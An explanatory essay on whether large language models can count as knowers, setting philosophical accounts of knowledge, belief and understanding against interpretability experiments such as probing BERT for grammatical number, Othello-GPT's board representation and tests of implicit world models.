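# Do machine-learning models know anything? The argument that they represent and act without being knowers

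## What does it mean to say that a model represents the world but knows nothing?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and they answer factual questions correctly often enough that people speak of what a model "knows". Several philosophers and cognitive scientists object to this way of speaking. They can grant that a model stores information about the world and that this information guides its output, but they deny that a model is the sort of thing that can know.

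In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, and it replies "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda". Both answers are correct, and Alice might naturally say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in the two cases. Bob understood that a person was asking and meant to tell her something. He could also have checked his answer by looking it up, asking someone better informed or arguing the matter out. The language model inside BOT is, in effect, only asked which words are likely to follow a given sequence of words, based on the statistics of an enormous body of human writing.

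Shanahan supports the point with a nursery rhyme. A model that supplies "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" does not thereby know a fact, because "twinkle twinkle little" does not state one. Knowing which word comes next must therefore differ from knowing where Burundi is. That distinction is right, but it does not show that a model which reliably supplies "Burundi" has no internal state about the geography, since such a state might produce the correct prediction. Shanahan anticipates this objection and replies that no mechanism formed inside the network can be sensitive to truth, because the network has no access to an outside reality against which to measure its words.

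*LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024) makes the argument more bluntly. It is a letter replying to the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, who had proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning that they reliably succeed at tasks by predicting text. The letter compares models with maps and abacuses. A map does not know the way home, and language models have no knowledge either, "Not because they are ignorant, but because they are models". Only someone who could know something can be ignorant of it. A traveller who has never heard of Burundi is ignorant of where it is, but can find out. An atlas cannot know where Burundi is, so it is not ignorant of this either, even if every border in it is right.

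The structural claim is that models lack knowledge because of the kind of system they are, however well they perform. A knower is a subject to which knowledge can properly belong, and on this view a model only carries information. Proponents differ over how widely the claim applies. Goddu and colleagues apply it to all language models. Shanahan argues that a language model by itself has no beliefs, and neither do simple programs like BOT, but he does not rule out beliefs in every system built around a model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish "epistemic agents" from systems that simulate the surface of agency, and they expressly deny that this distinction separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

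A different argument is that models make too many mistakes to count as knowing anything. This argument has weakened as models have improved. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional exams. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, add gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Models still fail in odd ways, and Millière and Buckner mention some that solve advanced problems but stumble on variants of the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. But anyone who relies on such failures has to make the case again with every new release. Defenders of the structural claim don't have this problem, but they have less evidence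 to draw on. If they deny that a model's successes show it knows something, they can't cite its mistakes to show that it doesn't, so their claim has to rest on an account of what knowledge is.

### Knowledge, belief and luck

The knowledge at issue is propositional, which means knowing that something is the case, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p.

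The truth condition rules out confident errors. Many people expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 US presidential election, and some might have said they knew she would, but nobody knew it, because she lost. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure. Thinking something fairly probable is not enough. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does.

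The truth condition is easily met in BOT's case, because Burundi is south of Rwanda regardless of whether BOT exists. The other two conditions concern what S believes and whether S is entitled to believe it, so they presuppose that S is a subject with beliefs. Defenders of the structural claim refuse to assume this about a model.

Most epistemologists think that knowledge requires all three conditions, but that the three together are not enough. Edmund Gettier made the point famous in 1963 with two cases in which someone infers a true belief from a justified false one. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case around 770. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had good grounds for it, but they did not know. Ruling out beliefs inferred from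 a falsehood does not solve the problem, because some cases involve no inference. For example, James sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one and believes that there is a dog in the field. His belief is true only because a real dog is a few feet away, out of his sight. No solution has won general acceptance.

Luck is the problem in these cases, and the worry also applies to machines. Millière and Buckner warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, for instance by relying on a superficial statistical pattern that happens to correlate with the correct answers. A program that answered "Burundi" to every question about Rwanda's neighbours would be right only about the southern border.

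Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if it came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that perception, memory and good reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The process can sometimes produce false beliefs, but well over half must be true. Because justification depends on how the belief was formed, the believer need not be able to give reasons for it. Some critics find this too generous. Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, whose perfectly reliable clairvoyance one day gives him the bare belief that the President is in New York. Norman has no evidence that he has any such power, and BonJour thinks his belief is unjustified even though a reliable process produced it.

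Reliabilism is a theory about beliefs, even though it seems the easiest theory for a machine to satisfy because it requires a good track record rather than reasons. David Armstrong, an earlier reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, so the thermometer stands for the belief, not the believer. A good record for BOT's answers would make BOT a good instrument, but to call BOT justified as well, a reliabilist would first have to show that it has a belief that could be justified.

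William shows that someone can believe something without knowing it, but it is less clear that anyone can know something without believing it. Colin Radford gave a possible example in 1966. Albert is asked in a quiz when Queen Elizabeth died. He thinks he is guessing, answers 1603, and is right, as he is on many other questions he thought he could not answer. Radford holds that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it and never forgot it, but does not believe it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found in 2013 that many ordinary speakers react the same way. Opponents reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he does not know the date after all. If Radford is right, proving that models have no beliefs would not quite prove that they have no knowledge. But the example gives little support to the claim that models know things, because Albert is a person who once studied some history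 and has many other beliefs, while a model may never have believed anything.

Some epistemologists also recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief. To find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, a teacher may simply count those who answer "Vienna". By that standard, a chatbot that gives the same answer also knows it, provided that the answer expresses a belief. Theories differ on whether a belief is a stored representation, a pattern of dispositions or a useful interpretation of behaviour, so they can disagree about whether a machine has beliefs.

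### Understanding and consciousness

"Understanding" is a looser word than "knowledge", and critics of language models use it in at least two senses. One is linguistic understanding, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* links to competence with words and their meanings. John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions, is about this sense. Another is a grasp of how or why things are connected, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, with very little idea of why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and it relates one thing to another. For example, someone understands why the coffee spilled by connecting the spill with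 the knee that jostled the table.

A system might have some of this connected understanding and still fail the belief condition on knowledge. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, note that philosophers standardly take knowledge to involve belief, and that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs. They suggest that accounts which treat understanding as a kind of knowledge could still extend to machines, through representations that are not beliefs but have similar causal or explanatory content. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves the term "principled understanding" for a model that has stopped relying on a collection of memorised facts and has developed a circuit connecting them, but says this understanding is still radically different from the human kind. A defender of the structural claim could accept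 all of this and still hold that the model knows nothing.

Whether a model knows anything is a separate question from whether it is conscious. The traditional analysis of knowledge does not mention experience, and Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree over whether even understanding requires it. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, partly because they lack features that leading theories require, such as the feedback loops that maintain internal states. Someone who accepts this could still argue either way about knowledge. Goddu and colleagues rest their case mainly on agency, arguing that a language model has no tasks of its own and that people use it for theirs.

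### How a language model produces an answer

Before Alice's question reaches the network, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model maps each number to a vector, a list of numbers that can encode something about what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. From the final vectors, the model computes a probability for every token in its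 vocabulary. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections in the network. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the values that arise inside the network while it processes a particular text, so they change with every question. Anything a model retains about Rwanda between conversations is in its weights, and if it uses that information to answer Alice, the traces are in its activations.

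Developers first train the network to predict text. An algorithm runs it over a corpus that often contains trillions of words, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Shanahan describes how a developer could get such a model to converse by placing a hidden script before the user's question. In the script, a clever AI agent correctly answers a few sample questions. To make a modern chatbot, developers train the base model further, using examples of good responses and human ratings of the model's output. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering. They may then connect the model to databases and other software so that it can work through a task in many steps. Engineers call the resulting system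 an "agent", but it may or may not be one in the philosopher's sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on the philosopher John Greco, treats a map of Midtown Manhattan as a vehicle of understanding. The map represents the streets, and a person who reads it grasps how they run, but the map itself does not use its lines. In a language model, by contrast, the activations of one layer feed the next, and if some of them carry information about Rwanda's borders, that information can affect which word comes out. A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Researchers can test for such states, and if a model has them, it uses its own representations in a way that no map does. Goddu and colleagues may still be right that a model is a tool, since the comparison with maps does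 not settle that question.

### Three senses of "architecture"

Some people think a model lacks knowledge because of the kind of system it is, and they often attribute this lack to its "architecture". The word can refer to the network's design, the way developers train it, or the organisation of the whole system, including its memory, goals, body and social standing. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish a base system (a technique such as the transformer, the dominant design for language models), a trained system (GPT-4 with its weights frozen), an embedded system (the same model with access to tools or the internet) and a distributed system (the model and its human user as one unit). An argument that is sound for one of these can fail for another.

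A transformer provably cannot solve some problems with many dependent steps in a single pass through its layers. Millière and Buckner explain that it can solve a larger class of problems, including some of these, when it writes out intermediate steps and takes them back in as input. For those problems, the architecture rules out a solution only in a single pass, not in a system that runs the network in a loop. Whether the written steps amount to reasoning is a separate question, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the steps' validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

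Arguments from training have a similar weakness. Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The inference leaves out later training for other purposes, and it mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the system does. Shanahan argues that even after training on human ratings, a model is still a model of how words follow one another, now skewed towards the words that raters approve of. That is a fair description of the model's output, but it does not cover what happens inside the network to produce it.

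Goddu and colleagues also argue from training. They argue that people acquire the idea of making something happen by acting, and that no amount of prediction from observations can support it. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red can predict the next colour without any notion of the traffic light outside that produces them. This is a serious objection to crediting a base model with the idea, since it has learned only from a fixed body of text. The argument needs a further premise to apply to a model that has also trained on feedback about its own attempts.

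Confusion is most likely over how the whole system is organised. Shanahan thinks it a category mistake to equate a bare model's grasp of word sequences with knowledge of the world, but he thinks it at least makes sense to say that the whole system has beliefs. For BOT the answer is still no, because BOT cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. Shanahan allows that a system that regularly consulted trustworthy sources and corrected itself would be a more compelling candidate. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare human judgement with a language model's in seven respects (grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value) and find a gap in each. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to them, accepts that the difference is real but objects to how they measure it, because they include the human's whole biological, social and institutional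 ecology but only the machine's generative core. Much of the asymmetry therefore comes from their premises. A person with a library card and colleagues should be compared with a model that has search tools, stored notes and users who correct it. The bare network's counterpart, if it has one, is some part of a brain.

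## Do models really store representations and act on them?

Most people who deny that models know anything accept that models represent things and act on what they represent. Shanahan accepts less, since he argues that no mechanism inside a network can be sensitive to truth when the network has access only to words. Researchers can test part of this dispute by reading a network's activations, changing them and seeing what happens to the output.

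Engineers often call a pattern of activation a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require the system to use the information as well. Millière and Buckner call these two requirements the information condition and the use condition. If a state meets the use condition, altering it should change the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is about.

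A state could meet both conditions and still have no way of being wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that information in this sense is always true, while a representation may be false. A rock that has lain in the sun carries information about the sunshine but can't misrepresent it. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezing room does misrepresent the temperature, because its function is to show it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that is usually triggered by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to function. If evolution selected the state for responding to flies, then it stands for flies, and responding to a bee is an error. For a network, training might do this selecting.

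Accounts differ on whether a state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. Harding's 2023 criteria for representation in language models include this requirement, along with information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But the requirement is hard to drop in a dispute about knowledge, because beliefs can be false, and a state that could never be wrong would be a poor candidate for a belief.

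### A test case from grammar

In the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb has to agree with "boy", not the nearer word "keys". A language model that reliably prefers "goes" to "go" might have an internal state that represents the subject as singular. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a state in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words in sentences.

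They began with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some feature from a network's activations alone. Their probe took the activation vector r for a word and computed the probability that the word was singular as σ(θ·r + b), where θ and b are learned from examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At every layer, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun was singular or plural. For a blank where the verb should go, it removed none at the input, since the blank looks the same in every sentence. By the middle layers it removed nearly all of it, because information about number had reached the blank from elsewhere in the sentence.

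A successful probe meets the information condition, but that condition is easy to meet. Lasri and colleagues cite earlier results that a network's activations hold about as much information as the original sentence, and that a complex probe may learn to compute a feature itself. A probe might therefore find information that the network never uses.

They therefore erased the information. The vector θ is a direction in activation space along which singular and plural words differ. Multiplying r by the matrix I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖² removes the part of r that lies along this direction and keeps the rest. They trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no such probe could tell singular from plural. BERT then got worse at agreement, especially where they had removed the most information. Erasing the directions that encode number in verbs from the noun's vector did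 no harm, so the damage did not come merely from changing the vectors. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered information in BERT instead of deleting it. When the experimenters changed what a word's vector encoded about the boundaries of a relative clause, BERT's choice of verb changed as English grammar predicts.

Testing for misrepresentation means finding a mistake, tracing it to a state with the wrong value, and correcting that state. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this with an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. A probe of the network's upper layer correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural 90% of the time when the network went on to choose the right verb form, but only 62% of the time when it chose the wrong one. The errors often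 began at the subject itself, so the researchers paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its activations towards the correct number and let it continue. Given "An official estimate issued in 2003", the original network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the adjustment, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability.

Accuracy on the ordinary test sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but there were only 41 of them, so the gain comes to about three sentences. The 369 nonsense variants are better evidence, and accuracy on those rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. Most of the mistakes remained, perhaps because the nudge was small or because they had other causes. Still, the nudge corrected some errors, as we would expect if the network had stored the wrong number and then acted on it.

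### Othello-GPT

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that models represent anything beyond language, because grammatical number is a fact about words. The best-known evidence on this question comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

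Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or a board. Each square was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the tokens themselves indicated that C4 lies next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top next-move prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on unrestricted games was still only 0.02%, so it cannot have been reproducing memorized games.

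They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes had error rates above 20%. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This was still only evidence that the activations contain information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a clever probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself.

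Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by changing that board. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's reading flipped to the opposite colour, and let the network finish its computation. If the network was using the board, its predictions should now be the moves that are legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. If the change had not affected the predictions, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, so the network had no stored answers for it from training. The average there was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

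Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these categories, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding a single vector at each layer flipped a disc, and the resulting predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. Since a linear probe can do very little computing, it is hard to maintain that the board exists only in the probe. Other networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

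Othello-GPT has a world model, if that means a representation that guides behaviour and whose internal relations mirror those of the thing represented. This is a difficulty for Shanahan's argument, because the network developed a mechanism that tracked the board after receiving only sequences of symbols. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. Every move list in the random games was legal and completely determined the position, whereas human writing about Rwanda contains mistakes and leaves most things out.

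### How coherent are the world models?

Some researchers set a higher standard and require a world model to be consistent across the whole domain. Othello-GPT's board does not explain everything the network does. If the network always computed legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. Changing the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, so the network probably uses shortcuts as well as the board. Later researchers, whose work is discussed by both Millière and Buckner and Goldstein and Levinstein, concluded that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", thousands of narrow and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable prediction. A board computed this way can still be accurate.

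Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual evidence of success is too weak. Suppose Connect Four were played on a board with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board was full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The paper therefore proposes two stricter tests. The compression test uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and the model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states, and the model should recognise which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

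They applied the tests to transformers that had learned to give directions around Manhattan. The training data consisted of turn-by-turn routes through a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic and one from random wandering.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read correctly by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
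|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-route model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The defects also mattered in practice. When random detours replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% it fell to 8%. The random-route model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

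That contrast suggests that much of the incoherence comes from the training data. Vafa and colleagues report a similar pattern in Othello, where the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while a version trained on championship games failed. Shortest routes and expert games are only a small part of the possible routes and games, and a network can predict them without learning the rest. If much of the incoherence does come from the data, these failures give little support to the claim that models lack knowledge because of the kind of system they are.

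Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The best model, a version of Qwen 1.5, did so 53% of the time. Those models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can give correct answers without a consistent picture of the situation.

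Another way to test what a model has learned is to give it a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn this easily, since Newton's law determines the force from masses and distances. But this model's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why, notes that gravitational forces did not emerge even in a GPT-2-sized transformer trained on 20 billion tokens.

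The orbit model may still represent something. Kepler had beliefs about where the planets were, and he predicted their orbits accurately without Newton's law of gravity. The experiment shows that a model can have a representation good enough for one task and useless for another. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where models adapting to new tasks tended to rely on which moves were legal rather than on the full board. Harding's criteria allow for this, because they define representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that such definitions lose generality. Generality matters for knowledge, because someone who knows where Burundi is can use the fact to answer a quiz question, plan a journey or notice a mistake on a map.

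### Large language models

In Othello, researchers can compare a model's representation of every square with the actual board. They have no complete answer key for a general-purpose language model, so its world model is much harder to test. Duede argued in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) that there was no good reason to think the parts of deep networks generally correspond to particular aspects of what they model. Evidence for some such correspondences has grown since then.

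Goldstein and Levinstein describe several of the results. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, an openly available text model. A language model might encode where Burundi is, although the probes alone do not show that Llama-2 uses this information. Work from 2025 addresses more directly whether a model uses what it encodes. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, turned particular inputs into outputs. When it wrote poetry, features for possible rhymes became active before it began the line that would end with them. It answered some questions by combining facts that it stored separately. It also used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and switched to language-specific machinery only near the end.

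Activation oracles, a newer technique from 2026, are language models trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They have detected misbehaviour introduced by further training. Goldstein and Levinstein think this method partly avoids the danger of finding information that the model never uses. But an oracle is also trained to interpret activations, so it might pick up unused information just as a probe can.

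These findings cover only small parts of very large systems. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares a catalogue of circuits to a list of engine parts, which does not explain how the engine works. One of Kelly's examples is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. That one task takes 26 attention heads in seven groups, in a model that is tiny by current standards. Millière and Buckner also consider it controversial whether ordinary language models use internal structures that mirror the real world, the way Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board.

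The case is therefore very strong for Othello-GPT, since researchers can read its board, alter it and check it against the rules. For large models, there is good evidence that particular states carry information and affect the output, including some states about things outside language. There is no comparable evidence that any of these models has a single consistent picture of the world. The premise that critics grant is reasonable if it means that models contain many representations, but less secure if it means that they have such a picture.

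### Can predicting words give a state the function of representing the world?

Whether any of these states can be wrong about the world still depends on their function. That function is easiest to identify for grammar. Training rewards a network for choosing "goes" after "the boy", and a state that tracks grammatical number helps it make that choice, so tracking number is plausibly the state's function. Millière and Buckner note that this function lies entirely within language. Training to predict the next word does not appear to give any state the function of tracking countries or rivers.

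Mollo and Millière propose that later training can supply such a function. When people rate a model's answers for factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help it get the facts right. If this is correct, whether a model represents the world depends on whether its training selected states for doing so. The model would not need a body or a camera, and having them would not be enough.

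Goldstein and Levinstein think that training on next-word prediction may be enough for a model to represent the world. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps the traits that help an animal to reproduce. They do not think it matters that training steps are directed while mutations are random. They also argue that a model could represent the world as a means to predicting text. The frog example supports this, since evolution favoured fly detectors only because catching flies helped frogs to reproduce. Similarly, Othello-GPT's training objective did not refer to a board, but the states that tracked the board survived because they improved the model's predictions.

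Unlike the records of the random Othello games, text can be wrong about the world. Suppose most writers mistakenly put Burundi north of Rwanda. Next-word prediction would then favour a state that produced "north". That state might be false about Burundi or true about what people write, and the reward for prediction would be the same either way. The example of the frog, flies and bees raised the same difficulty.

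A defender of next-word prediction can reply that a model has to predict more than one sentence. The real position of Burundi might explain travellers' accounts, distances and border disputes better than a list of common phrases would. Research that Goldstein and Levinstein cite gives this reply some support. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by a hidden process, and found that the activations encoded probabilities about the hidden state of the process, including information about the future beyond the next token. But the process in such an experiment follows fixed rules, whereas people often write things they wrongly believe.

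Training for accuracy separates the two possibilities more clearly, because a rater who checks a map will mark "north" as wrong even if most of the internet says it. A rater who relies on the same mistaken websites, however, will reward the same mistake. So the case for states that can be wrong about the world is stronger for an assistant whose training included reliable feedback about facts than for a base model.

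## Which accounts of knowledge would count a model as a knower?

The Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, Japan. L. A. Paul uses this fact as an example when she asks what a language model can know. Suppose a chatbot names the right city, and one of its internal states represents the garden's location and helps to produce the answer. Several accounts of knowledge would then count the chatbot as a knower, or come close. Anyone who disagrees has to name a condition that the chatbot fails to meet, and that condition will depend on the account.

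### Reliable answers

Reliabilism seems to be the account that most easily counts a model as a knower. The chatbot's answer is true, and the chatbot doesn't have to cite a guidebook, because reliabilism requires only that the process behind a true answer mostly produces truths.

It is hard to say which process produced the answer "Okayama". A chatbot that gave that answer whenever it met the word "Korakuen" would be wrong about Koishikawa Korakuen, a garden in Tokyo. The same chatbot might be excellent on famous Japanese gardens, decent on Japanese geography and poor on gardens in general. Its process could be described as answering questions about any of these three subjects, and each description gives a different success rate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It arises for people too, but we can usually say roughly what someone relied on, such as eyesight or memory. A language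 model uses one network for geography, poetry and legal advice, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on gardens. Reliabilists might do better to identify the process by the internal states that produced the answer, where researchers can find them.

Even a precise success rate would not establish that the chatbot believes its answer. Ernest Sosa distinguishes a higher grade of knowledge, which requires reflection on one's own competence, from a lower grade that does not, but even the lower grade requires belief. A critic who accepts reliabilism can therefore deny that the chatbot knows its answer simply by denying that it believes it.

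### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of a true proposition that a system has in virtue of its abilities. For a language model, these abilities include giving coherent and mostly accurate responses to a wide range of requests, so one lucky answer would not be enough. Yildirim and Paul think the abilities come from inferring what task a piece of text poses. For example, "TL;DR" often comes before a summary on the internet, and a network that learns this can better predict the words that follow.

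Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, which a person has when she uses a world model to grasp a fact about real things. On their account, a world model has to capture causes as well as structure. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere would be easier. They suggest that GPT-4 might be comparing how plausible the phrases are given its training text, which would work for common phrases but less well for rare ones.

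Twenty answers from a 2023 model can't establish this or show how current models behave, but they illustrate how instrumental knowledge could depend on wording. A person who pictures a box wobbling on a ball doesn't have to start again if the problem mentions a cube instead.

The two kinds of knowledge can overlap. Yildirim and Paul cite Othello-GPT as evidence that a network can recover a world model from prediction alone, but point out that its training covered a small domain very densely and that every square had its own token. The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. In one study, the similarities between colours in language models' internal vectors correlated at only about 0.2 with how similar the colours look to people, even though people write a great deal about colour. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect a trade-off. A detailed world model takes a lot of computation, and training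 will favour only as much detail as common tasks require. Answering a quiz question about Koraku-en requires little more than a link between two names, whereas planning a day trip there from Osaka also requires information about distances and railways.

Paul has since revised the traditional conditions on knowledge to fit such systems. On her account, the chatbot knows that the garden is in Okayama if this is true, the chatbot has an instrumental belief that it is, and reliable performance justifies that belief. The truth condition is traditional and the justification condition is close to reliabilism, so her account differs from earlier ones mainly in its notion of instrumental belief. Instrumental belief has to require less than the belief critics have in mind, or they would deny that the chatbot has one. It also has to require more than a correct output, or it would add nothing to reliable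 performance. An internal state like Othello-GPT's representation of the board, which the network uses to make its predictions, would meet both requirements.

Paul also gives a taxonomy that runs from worms to people, so a model could have a place on it without being much like a person. A chatbot is hard to place because it can do things a worm can't, such as answer thousands of questions about Japan, but it doesn't need anything, whereas a worm following a chemical trail needs the food it leads to. Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that the chatbot's tasks belong to the people who use it.

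### Tacit knowledge

If a system can be right about balls and boxes but wrong about spheres and cubes, it matters whether its answers come from one internal state or many separate ones. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

Davies built on an example from Gareth Evans, in which a small language has ten names and ten predicates that combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned what the 20 words mean and works out the sentences from them. Both understand the same sentences, so a comprehension test would not distinguish them. But if the second speaker forgets what one name means, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, because her understanding of them depended on the same piece of information.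 She had tacit knowledge of the rule for that name, even if she could never have stated it.

Davies set three constraints on a system's tacit knowledge of a rule. The system's inputs and outputs must be describable as having meanings that fit the rule. A single internal cause must explain all the cases that fall under the rule, and the inputs must share some structure that activates that cause. Davies denied that neural networks could meet these constraints. Budding argues that certain features of the design of language models do meet them, but calls the evidence preliminary in a talk on the same subject, *Investigating LLMs internal processing through tacit knowledge*.

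A garden's location isn't a rule, but many answers depend on it. Researchers could alter the internal state that produces the answer "Okayama" and see whether the chatbot's answers about the nearest railway station and the distance to Hiroshima also change. If the answers all changed together, they would have a common cause, as the ten sentences do. Requiring a common cause makes tacit knowledge a stricter notion than instrumental knowledge. A system that performed well by using 100 unrelated tricks might have instrumental knowledge, but not tacit knowledge of any rule connecting them.

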